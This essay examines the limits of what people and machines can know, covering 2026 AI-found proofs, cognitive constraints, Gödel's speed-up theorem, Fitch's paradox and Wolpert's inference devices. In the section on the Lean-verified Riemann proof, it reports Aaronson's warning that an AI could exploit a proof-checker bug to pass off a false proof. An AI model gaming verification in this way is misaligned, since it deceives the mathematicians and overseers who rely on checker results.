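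No machine could determine R(5,5) by checking every colouring. If every operation the universe has performed had tested a different colouring of 43 points, only about one in 10¹⁵² of the colourings would have been checked. A quantum computer using Lov Grover's search algorithm would need only about the square root of the number of trials, but that is still about 10¹³⁶. Even if it could skip every colouring that merely reorders the points of another, it would need more than 10¹⁰⁹ steps. An AI with the best possible hardware would therefore also need a better method than checking every colouring.

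The number of colourings does not show how hard it is to find a proof. Angeltveit and McKay dealt with far more than 10²⁷² colourings using ordinary computers, and the argument about Ann covers 32,768 in a few sentences. The exact value of R(5,5) certainly has a proof, since checking every colouring would be one, but nobody knows how long the shortest proof is, and mathematicians have no method for finding out. It might be a few pages that no one has thought of, or a computation that a data centre could finish in a month. It might take more than 10¹²⁰ steps, in which case no physical reasoner could complete it.

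## What the machine proofs of 2026 show about human limits

People can miss a short proof for a long time. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, only a few pages long, that solved a problem number theorists had failed to solve for decades. Other machine proofs from the same autumn are too long or too strange for anyone to have fully understood yet. These proofs test three separate abilities: finding a proof, checking that it is correct, and understanding why the theorem is true. For example, a student can understand a textbook proof she could never have found, and a program such as Lean can check a proof that nobody understands.

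### A short proof that people missed

Number theorists study prime numbers with infinite sums called Dirichlet L-functions. One of them is 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + …. In the relevant sums, each term 1/n^s is multiplied by χ(n), which is 1, −1 or 0 and repeats after q terms. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a number β extremely close to 1 at which such a sum equals zero. Such zeros would spoil estimates of how evenly the primes spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. OpenAI's model proved that they don't exist. More exactly, there is a constant c greater than 0 such that (1 − β) × log q is at least c for every q.

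Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, gives a version that runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose there is such a zero. By a classical inequality, χ(p) is then −1 for most primes p, if small primes count for more than large ones.
2. Consider the numbers θ = a + b√D + c√2 + d√(2D), where D is q or −q and a, b, c and d are whole numbers below some limit. For the primes in step 1, θ^p leaves the same remainder on division by p as θ does after √D, and sometimes √2 as well, has changed sign.
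3. Take polynomials in three variables, and put in θ and its two versions with changed signs. Because of step 2, the values can leave relatively few patterns of remainders on division by P, a large product of these primes. There are more polynomials than patterns, so two polynomials share one. Subtract one from the other. Every value of the difference is divisible by P but too small to be a nonzero multiple of it, so every value is 0.
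4. The difference is therefore a polynomial of low degree that equals zero at all these points. David Masser proved in 1981 that any such polynomial must have a higher degree, which is a contradiction.

OpenAI's original proof is nine pages long according to Kerr's references, but eight according to *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The article reports that Kerr's proof takes six pages and Ben Green of Oxford's takes five. It also quotes the number theorist Abhishek Saha, who asked how mathematicians could have missed a five-page proof for decades.

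Mathematicians may have missed the proof partly because its ingredients came from different specialties. In *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, Banks (2026) notes that the method is familiar from transcendence theory, the study of numbers such as π that solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. The method needs only one fact about L-functions, the classical inequality. Everything in Kerr's version was available by 1981, but nobody combined the pieces for 45 years.

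Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford took the episode as a strong hint that P ≠ NP, since experts can check in hours a proof they had failed to find in decades. That inference seems too quick, because P versus NP concerns how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, and a single proof found by a machine shows mainly that people had been searching in the wrong places.

People now understand this proof well. Banks worked through every line and posted a 19-page account dated 11 October, five days after the release. He also showed that c can be 0.003, whereas the original gave no value. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026) extends the argument to other number systems. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed using AI to work out what each version implies about an old problem of Gauss's, so that mathematicians could compare the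 strengths of the arguments.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … extended to complex numbers, equals zero only at numbers with real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Equivalently, the number of primes up to n stays within roughly √n of a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper to explain it.

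A person who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than eight years to get through it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after one day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They confirmed four things:

- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
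- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people tried this.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept every step.

Only the first of these requires mathematical judgment, and it concerns a short statement experts had already examined. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, warned that bugs in Lean had previously allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. Two of the checkers that accepted this proof come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

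Proofs written in prose can be harder to trust. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Understanding has come more slowly. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and puts this one last. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

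People do have an outline of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is a one-sided bound on how far certain sums over primes can stray from their expected values. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would eventually push the sums past that bound, so no such zero exists. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros on the other side. The bound comes from long chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in classical language but doesn't yet prove any of them.

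The number of lines is a poor measure of how hard the proof is to understand. Number theorists have understood Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about thirty years, yet *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the Lean version Claude completed in 2026 ran to some fourteen million lines. Much of the code in such proofs builds standard theory that Lean's library lacks. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the Riemann proof. Volunteers who tried to trim the rest by deleting unused code could remove at most about 8 per cent.

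Rewriting worked far better. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Reading the compact edition at five seconds a line would take 13 working days. Understanding a line's purpose is much harder than reading it, but the obstacle was mostly due to how the first draft was written, since it shrank more than two-hundredfold in five days.

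### An alien construction

In a unique game, each of many unknowns takes one of k values, and each condition links two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, if A is red then B must be green, and if A is blue then B must be red. If all the conditions can hold together, a solution is easy to find by choosing a value for one unknown, following the links, and starting again with another value if they lead to a conflict.

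In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard if a few conditions may fail. For any small fraction ε, there should be a k for which it is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP, to distinguish games in which nearly all the conditions can hold (a fraction 1 − ε) from games in which hardly any can (at most ε). The conjecture implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible unless P = NP. One such method divides the points of a network into two groups and guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the largest possible number of links between them.

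OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture with a Lean certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards proving it for much of her career, read the paper that night. Aaronson (2026) published her messages about it in *The Mathocalypse*. The proof rests on a new error-correcting code, a way of writing data that makes damage detectable. Moshkovitz called the code bizarre and its recursive construction "some alien craziness". She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked what one component achieved, OpenAI's model Astra had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

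Some of her complaints were about the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, even though known results seemed to rule that out. The code would still be strange in a better-written paper. But Moshkovitz suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code, and she expected people to learn a lot "from the aliens". Her messages record a specialist's first reading, so they are weak evidence about what specialists could understand after a year of study.

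People may also have been close to related results. According to a Quanta Magazine report cited by 新智元, Dor Minzer's team at MIT heard rumours of OpenAI's work in September and hurried to publish its own proof of a variant before the release.

### The October release

The three proofs are exceptional even among machine proofs. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9.3 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and special cases of another 27 per cent. The full solutions number about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems tried. Of the 372 results, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate, and only 21 per cent were counterexamples. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service.

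A problem may have gone unsolved because the model needed more time or a better prompt, since most of the results came from a single prompt. The problem may have required an idea the model could not produce, its shortest proof may have been too long, or the usual axioms may not settle it. Because the failure rate doesn't reveal the cause, it doesn't show that any of the remaining 3,600 or so problems is beyond AI, let alone unknowable.

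Some of the limits the release seemed to show lasted only a few weeks. Its strongest result on the Riemann hypothesis was a proof that the relevant zeros have real part at most 7/8, which is 3/8 away from the line where the hypothesis places them. Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis 45 days later, though their proof took months of work guided by an expert rather than a single prompt.

Machines solved these problems with a few hours of computing after mathematicians had tried and failed, in some cases for decades. So a long record of human failure is weak evidence that a problem is impossible, or even that its proof is long.

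### Measured limits on human thought

Psychologists have measured two constraints that may explain part of the difference. One is working memory, the information a person can hold in mind and use at once. In a 1997 experiment, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel showed people between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second. After a blank of just under a second, the squares returned, and in some trials one had changed colour. People almost always noticed a change among up to three squares, and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve.

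Nelson Cowan, who reviewed many such experiments in 2001, concluded that adults can hold about four items. For a version of the test that asks about a single square, he estimated the number K like this:

K = N × (H − F)

N is the number of squares, H is the proportion of real changes that people report, and F is the proportion of trials without a change in which they report one anyway. The formula assumes that people know the answer if the square is among the K they remember, and guess otherwise. Someone who sees eight squares, reports 60 per cent of the changes and reports a change in 10 per cent of the trials without one has a K of 8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 4.

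In 2008, Paul Bays and Masud Husain disputed the idea that working memory has four fixed slots. In their experiments, people remembered each item less precisely as the number of items grew. This suggests that working memory is a limited resource divided among the items, though its capacity is small on either view.

Training changes what counts as an item. In a 1980 study, a student known as SF practised recalling random digits for more than 230 hours and increased his span from 7 to 79. He did this largely by treating groups of digits as running times, such as a good time for the mile. He could still recall only about six letters, because the training had improved how he grouped digits but had not changed his underlying capacity.

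The other constraint is speed. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour conveys about ten bits a second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of ordinary English carries about one bit because the earlier letters make it easy to guess, so typing conveys about ten bits a second. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a champion who inspects it for about five and a half seconds before solving it blindfolded takes in about 12 bits a second. The senses take in something like a billion bits a second, so almost none of that information affects what a person does. At ten bits a second, a person would convey less than four gigabytes in a hundred years.

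The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the brain handles far more information than this estimate allows when it controls movement, such as balancing the body. That matters little for mathematics, which doesn't depend on this kind of control. A more relevant problem is that the estimate counts choices among possibilities known in advance. A mathematician who thinks for a month and then writes down one decisive equation has produced very few bits, and the estimate doesn't measure how much thinking went into them. It is better evidence of how fast people can take in a finished proof than of how fast they can invent one.

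### What paper and software change

Writing on paper overcomes much of the limit on how much a person can hold in mind. Someone who can hold only four items can still multiply two 100-digit numbers on paper, because she needs only a few digits at a time. Mathematicians also deliberately do what SF did with running times. They give a complicated object a name, such as "Landau–Siegel zero", and then reason about it as a single item.

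Software almost entirely removes the human limits on checking proofs, provided that people trust the checker and can read the statement it has checked. AI now does much of the work of finding proofs, but people still have to understand the mathematics themselves. Software can reduce the amount they have to take in by shortening a proof, explaining a step or collecting scattered claims, as Astra did for Moshkovitz, but they must still absorb the rest at human speed.

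Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, and that the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis is therefore not a proof. One can accept their point about insight without accepting their definition. The code gives excellent reason to believe that the hypothesis is true, and whether to call it a proof is partly a choice of words. As a practical remedy, Sanderson (2026) proposes in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians get the sort of credit for good explanations that they used to get for new proofs.

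### Short theorems with enormous proofs

There are limits to how much a proof can be shortened. In 1936 Gödel announced that stronger axioms can make some proofs enormously shorter, a result now called his speed-up theorem. He gave no detailed proof, but Samuel Buss supplied one in 1994 for Gödel's original version, which measures length in lines. The idea is easiest to see if one counts symbols instead. One can use the method from Gödel's incompleteness theorems to write a fairly short statement S that means "ZFC has no proof of S with fewer than 10¹³⁰ symbols".

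1. Suppose ZFC did have a proof of S that short. Then S would be false, and ZFC could prove it false by setting out the short proof and counting its symbols. ZFC would prove both S and its negation.
2. So if ZFC is consistent, S has no proof that short, which means that S is true.
3. ZFC can nevertheless prove S. There are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10¹³⁰ symbols, and one can go through them all and show that none is a proof of S. By step 2, this proof and every other one in ZFC has at least 10¹³⁰ symbols.

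The visible universe could have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations so far, so no physical reasoner could write the proof out. But steps 1 and 2 establish S in a few lines if we assume that ZFC is consistent. Adding that assumption as an axiom makes the proof short, but the enlarged system has a similar statement whose proof in that system is also too long to write out.

The number in S can be any size. If it is 10¹² symbols, a person writing one symbol a second would need at least 31,700 years to write the proof, while a data centre could store all of it. For every finite mind that works from fixed axioms, some theorems therefore have proofs that are too long, but a faster mind with more memory can handle longer proofs. No program can calculate an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of the theorem. If one could, a program could decide whether any statement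 is provable by checking every proof up to that limit, which Church and Turing proved impossible.

Gödel's argument produces artificial statements, and nobody knows how many of the theorems mathematicians care about are like them. The Riemann hypothesis could have been one. The compact edition shows that the hypothesis has a proof of at most 76,000 lines, given what is already in Mathlib, and the shortest proof may be much shorter.

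### Closed to people, or only slow to find?

Cognitive closure, as Vlerick and Boudry define it, must hold in principle, so a few weeks of confusion about these results cannot establish that machines have begun to reach truths closed to the human mind. The evidence for that reading is that specialists found the unique games proof alien and that nobody can yet explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. But people formulated all three problems themselves, so they at least had the concepts needed to state the answers.

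On the other reading, people just search slowly. Landau–Siegel zeros are the strongest example, but there are others. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that more than two thirds of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie on the line that would contain all of them if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The previous best result was slightly more than 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then found a new proof based on two older papers, and asked whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years before Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a similar case, in which an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in May. Mathematicians streamlined the proof, substantially improved the result within weeks, and used related techniques to disprove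 a version of another Erdős conjecture.

AI often helped with this later work. Kerr thanks ChatGPT, and Banks wrote his first draft with Claude. This help makes the cases weaker evidence of what people could find alone, but it does not count against their understanding, just as a teacher's help does not count against a student's.

A more serious problem is that the proofs people have understood so far may be the easy ones. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, by checking nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A version from 1997 still needs 633, and after fifty years nobody has found a proof that a person could comfortably check by hand. The Riemann and unique games proofs might be just as hard to shorten. Even then, people could follow the strategy and any particular case, but there would be too many cases to check them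 all. Slow search is therefore much better supported than the other reading, but it is established only for the proofs that people have learned to explain.

People could still fall permanently behind machines because they work more slowly. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas in the Riemann proof, and OpenAI released results on 372 problems in one day. If machines keep producing proofs faster than people can absorb them, most known theorems may eventually have proofs that nobody has understood, even if a person could have understood any one of them.

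## Fitch's paradox and truths that nobody can know

Alonzo Church found a short argument that if there is a truth nobody ever knows, then there is also a truth nobody could know. Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, and philosophers call it Fitch's paradox or the paradox of knowability. The argument assumes almost nothing about minds, so it applies to a superhuman AI as well as to people.

### The knowability principle

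The knowability principle holds that for every truth, it is possible that someone at some time knows it. Several theories of truth and meaning need this principle or something close to it. Verificationists held that the meaning of a statement lies in how one would verify it, which rules out truths that nobody could verify. Michael Dummett's anti-realism also requires that people could in principle verify every truth. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce took truth to be what inquirers would agree on if they continued their inquiries to the end.

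The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) describes such theories as a middle way between the claim that people already know every truth, which is obviously false, and the claim that the truths are whatever God would know, which explains nothing.

### The proof

Suppose a shopkeeper in 1900 had a jar of buttons that nobody ever counted. The jar, the buttons and the shop's records have since been destroyed. The number of buttons was either even or odd. Let p be the statement that it was even, and suppose p is true.

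Kp means "someone at some time knows that p", ◇ means "it is possible that", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The knowability principle is p → ◇Kp, for every statement p.

| Line | Formula | Meaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p ∧ ¬Kp | The number was even, and nobody ever knows it | Assumption |
| 2 | ◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Someone could know line 1 | The knowability principle, applied to line 1 |
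| 3 | K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Someone does know line 1 | Supposed for the sake of argument |
| 4 | Kp ∧ K¬Kp | Someone knows p, and someone knows that nobody ever knows p | Whoever knows "A and B" knows A and knows B |
| 5 | Kp ∧ ¬Kp | Someone knows p, and nobody ever knows p | Whatever anyone knows is true |
| 6 | ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Nobody knows line 1 | Line 5 is a contradiction, so line 3 is false |
| 7 | ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp) | Nobody could know line 1 | Lines 3 to 6 use only logic and the nature of knowledge, so they hold in every possible situation |

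Line 7 contradicts line 2. Anyone who keeps the principle must therefore deny line 1, and the same argument works for any other unknown truth. The principle thus implies that every truth is known by someone at some time.

Each half of line 1 can be known separately. The shopkeeper could have counted the buttons, and we already have good reason to believe that nobody will ever know that their number was even. But nobody can know both halves together, because if anyone knew the first, the second would be false. We can also be confident that there is an unknowable truth about the jar without knowing which it is. It is either "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it" or the same statement with "odd".

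### Church's reports and Fitch's paper

Church sent the argument to Fitch in 1945, as the anonymous referee of a paper in which Fitch tried to define value. Fitch proposed, roughly, that something is valuable to you if knowing some truth would make you want it. Unknowable truths cause trouble for this definition because it would require supposing that you know them, which is impossible. When Fitch published the proof in *A Logical Analysis of Some Value Concepts* (1963), he used it to explain why his definition covered only knowable truths. He apparently saw nothing paradoxical in it.

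The proof attracted little notice until W. D. Hart and Colin McGinn rediscovered it in 1976. Philosophers then began to treat it as a refutation of verificationism. McGinn later introduced the idea of cognitive closure. The referee's identity came to light only in 2005, according to the encyclopedia's article by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno.

### Replies and their costs

Neil Tennant restricts the knowability principle to truths that we can suppose someone knows without contradicting ourselves. Line 1 is not such a truth, so the proof cannot start. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Tennant replied that the restriction leaves open the interesting question of whether any truth is unknowable because of its subject matter rather than its logical form.

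Timothy Williamson argued that the restricted principle still leads to contradiction. Suppose there is a piece of Roman pottery in a certain spot and nobody ever knows it. Let n be the number of books now on his desk. The statement "The pottery is there, and if anyone ever knows that it is, n is even" is then true, because nobody ever knows about the pottery. If the statement is knowable, then in some possible situation someone knows it. That person also knows that the pottery is there, so n is even in that situation. But n is a particular number, such as 13, and no number is even in one situation and odd in another, so n is in fact even. The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" proves that n is odd, which contradicts the first result. Tennant answered that if n is 13, knowing the first statement would imply that 13 is even, which is a contradiction, so his restriction already excludes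 that statement.

Brogaard and Salerno derive the unwelcome conclusion in another way. They assume that if someone knows something, then someone knows that it is known. They also assume that only truths are knowable. Suppose that p is true but unknown. By Tennant's principle, someone could know p. In that situation, someone would also know that p is known. So "p is known" is knowable, and therefore true, which contradicts the supposition that p is unknown. A defender of Tennant can reject either assumption, but many anti-realists find both attractive.

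Dorothy Edgington revised the principle that every truth is knowable. On her version, if p is actually true, then someone in a possible situation could know that p is true in the actual one. If the shopkeeper had counted her buttons, she might have known that in the actual situation the number was even and nobody ever found out. Her knowledge would not contradict this, because she would have it in a different situation from the one in which nobody found out.

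Williamson asked how someone in another possible situation could think about ours in particular, since her "actually" refers to her own situation and nothing that happens in ours can affect her. Edgington replied that the two situations could share a history up to the moment of counting, which might give her a way to single ours out. Williamson also pointed out that if p is actually true, then "p is actually true" is a necessary truth, so Edgington's principle covers only necessary truths and not those that could have been false, such as p itself.

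Intuitionists reject the classical step from "it is not the case that p is false" to "p is true", so they can accept that no truth is unknown without concluding that every truth is known by someone. Williamson suggested in 1982 that Fitch's proof gives anti-realists a reason to adopt intuitionistic logic. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) goes further, arguing that the paradox arises only if one reads the knowability principle classically.

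This reply works better for mathematics than for buttons. Intuitionists must still accept that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. So if nobody ever knows that the number of buttons was even, it was not even. And if nobody ever knows that it was not even, then it is false that it was not even. These conclusions contradict each other, so intuitionists cannot say that neither claim is ever known. They can say only that not every question gets an answer. This is at least a natural position in mathematics, where they take truth to consist in having a proof, but it is much harder to believe that the number of buttons depends on whether anyone finds it out.

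Williamson accepts the proof. He calls it an embarrassment to theories whose defenders overlooked a simple counterexample, but not a paradox. Kvanvig, Brogaard and Salerno still find it puzzling that a claim about what people could know implies a claim about what they do know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong. But the replies of Tennant and Edgington don't make line 1 knowable in the sense the proof uses. *Unknown Truths and Unknowable Truths* (Fan, 2023) notes that Edgington admits this. Someone who has no independent reason to think that every truth must be knowable loses nothing by accepting Williamson's view.

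Fan also lists weaker meanings of "knowable". In one of them, a truth is knowable if someone could later learn that it used to be true. "The number is even, and nobody knows it yet" is knowable in this sense, because someone who counts the buttons then knows that it used to be true. The word "ever" in line 1 rules out learning the truth afterwards in this way.

### Truths that no human can know

Fitch's published proof did not specify who the knowers were or when they knew things, and *Frederic Fitch and epistemic blindspotting* (1990) supplied a version that does. One can also limit the knowers to a group. The proof uses only two properties of K: whoever knows a conjunction knows both parts, and whatever anyone knows is true. "Some human at some time knows that" has both properties as well. Write K_H for it, and repeat the proof:

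1. Suppose that p is true and no human ever knows p.
2. If some human knew this, that human would know p.
3. It would also be true that no human ever knows p, which contradicts step 2.
4. So no human could know "p, and no human ever knows p".

Now suppose an AI knows the same statement. Then the AI knows p and no human ever does, which is not a contradiction. The AI might work out the number of buttons from a microscopic trace on an old photograph, and have good reason to think that no human will ever find out. But it could not pass its knowledge of the statement on to people. If it told them the number and they had good reason to believe it, they would know p, and the statement would be false.

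So this is a truth that humans cannot know and an AI can, but the reason has nothing to do with human brains. By the same argument, no left-handed person can know "p, and no left-handed person ever knows p", although right-handed people can. Similarly, no AI can know "p, and no AI ever knows p", although a person can. Only the original version, in which "nobody" covers every knower, is a truth that no one at all can know.

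Such truths are unknowable because of their form, not their depth. A child can understand the statement about the buttons, whereas a mind that is cognitively closed to a theory cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. David Chalmers argues that someone with a complete description of the world could in principle work out every truth from it, and Fitch's proof does not threaten this claim. From such a description, one could deduce that *if* the world is like this, the number was even and nobody ever knows it. But nobody can know that the description is true of the world she lives in.

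### Could people and machines know everything between them?

The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone showed that people and AIs cannot divide up all the truths, with each truth known to at least one of them, unless one of them knows everything. Suppose that Alice never knows some truth p and an AI never knows some truth q. Then neither ever knows "p and q", because that would require knowing both parts. The same reasoning works for any finite number of knowers if we choose, for each knower, a truth that they never know and join these truths with "and". So if there are finitely many knowers and none is omniscient, some truth is unknown to all of them, and Fitch's argument turns it into a truth that none of them could know.

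Fan (2026), in *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes*, tries to block both arguments by denying that two propositions a mind can grasp always combine into a third that it can grasp. Suppose that p and q are true and are the only propositions that can be grasped. If Alice knows p and Bob knows q, then someone knows each graspable truth, though neither person knows both. "p and q" is not a counterexample, because it cannot be grasped. This restriction is plausible for a conjunction of a billion facts, which no person could hold in mind, but much less plausible for "the number was even, and nobody ever knows it", which is easy to grasp.

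### Wolpert's inference devices

Fitch's proof is about truths that mention knowledge. A similar limit applies to any person or machine that belongs to the universe it studies. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert treated observing, predicting and remembering as ways of answering yes-or-no questions, and defined an "inference device" as follows:

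- Consider all the histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are.
- In each history the device has a setup, which includes its question, its program and its data, and gives an answer, yes or no. Each answer occurs in at least one history.
- The device can infer a quantity if, for every value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does it have this value?" The answer must be correct in every allowed history with that setup.

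Wolpert proved that every device fails to infer some quantity. One example is the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" But "yes" is wrong because the device's answer is then not no, and "no" is wrong because its answer is then no. This is a diagonal argument like the one for the halting problem.

The question need not mention the device. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe displays its answer at 11 a.m. Take every state the universe could be in at 11 with "yes" on the display, and use the laws of physics to work out the state each leads to at noon. Then ask the computer whether the universe at noon will be outside this set of noon states. The computer cannot be sure of answering correctly, even if it can solve the halting problem, answers only after noon, or has had the correct answer written into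 its program. Laplace's imagined intelligence could not escape this limit by building helpers, because the intelligence and its helpers together count as one device.

A simpler argument by Josef Rukavicka reaches a similar conclusion with stronger assumptions. A person asks a device whether they will watch television or listen to the radio this evening, then does the opposite of what it predicts. The computer science blog post *Laplace's Demon* (2014) objects that the device might take longer than a day to answer, and that a predictable person might not be free to do the opposite. A reader of the post suggested replacing the person with a machine that always does the opposite, which removes the second problem. Other readers pointed out that the device could withhold its prediction. None of these objections affects Wolpert's argument, in which the device's own answer makes it wrong.

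Critics have asked how much the theorem adds. In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Aaronson said that the limits on predicting a universe you belong to had always seemed fairly obvious to him, and that Laplace would probably have agreed, though he saw some use in spelling out the assumptions. Wolpert concedes that some of the proofs are almost trivial but thinks the interest lies in their implications. The physicist Philippe Binder suggested that physicists can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". That doesn't follow if a theory of everything is a set of laws, because the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from learning all the laws. It shows only that no one can be certain of correctly answering every question about the events those laws govern.

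### Two devices that study each other

A second device may be able to infer what the first cannot. An AI might predict a person's answer to "Will you answer no?" without difficulty. But Wolpert proved that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers, provided that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other:

1. If Alice can infer Bob's answer, she has a setup for the question "Is Bob's answer yes?" With that setup, her answer is always the same as his.
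2. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, he has a setup for the question "Is Alice's answer no?" With that setup, his answer is always the opposite of hers.
3. Both setups can occur in the same history. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

So if an AI can infer a person's answers in this sense, the person cannot infer the AI's. The theorem does not imply that the more intelligent of the two must be the one that succeeds, and it also applies to two AIs. Wolpert also defined a stronger kind of inference, in which one device can impose any setup on the other and still infer its answer. No two devices can do this to each other, even if their setups are not independent.

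These results are about guaranteed correctness, and they change if a device may sometimes be wrong. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example in which two devices infer each other almost perfectly because the conflicting setups in step 3 hardly ever occur together. Accuracy is still limited if each device has two setups that are equally likely whatever the other device's setup is. In that case, if we score accuracy from 0 for guessing to 1 for always being right, the product of the two devices' scores cannot exceed ¼. For example, both can score ½ if each always answers one of its two questions correctly and guesses at the other.

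## Arguments that use these results wrongly

Wolpert's theorem applies to both people and machines. Other writers have used closely related theorems to argue that human minds surpass every machine, that physics can have no final theory, or that AI can never complete science. The theorems are correct, but each conclusion depends on an extra premise that is easy to mistake for part of the theorem.

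### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture in 1951, Gödel discussed what his incompleteness theorems imply about the human mind. He had in mind an idealized mathematician, with unlimited time and memory, who never makes a slip. The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Suppose some machine can prove exactly the same statements of arithmetic as the idealized mathematician.
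2. The mathematician proves only truths, so the machine does too.
3. By the first incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot prove a certain true statement. It cannot prove the statement's negation either, because that is false.
4. The mathematician can therefore prove neither of them. The statement is "absolutely undecidable", meaning that no proof a human mind could ever find would settle it.

Either no machine matches the idealized mathematician, or some problems of arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable, or both. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. He thought that resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would make it possible to prove that the mind is not a machine.

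Arnon Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, denies that even the disjunction is a mathematical fact. The disjunction presupposes a definite collection of everything people can prove, but mathematicians disagree about which proofs are valid. Euclid, for example, would have rejected the infinite collections that Gödel used freely. Despite this objection, the disjunction follows if there is a definite collection of everything people can prove and it contains only truths.

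The disjunction is also about an idealized mathematician. In the formal version that Koellner uses, this mathematician knows every truth of first-order logic, although most of them have more symbols than the visible universe has particles. The disjunction therefore has no bearing on whether real people can do mathematics that real computers cannot.

### Lucas's argument

Ten years after Gödel's lecture, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that the theorems do prove that the mind is not a machine:

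1. Any machine that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to a formal system.
2. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove its Gödel sentence, which amounts to "This system does not prove this sentence".
3. A person looking at the system from outside can see that the sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something the machine cannot. The same is true of every machine, so no machine is equivalent to a mind.

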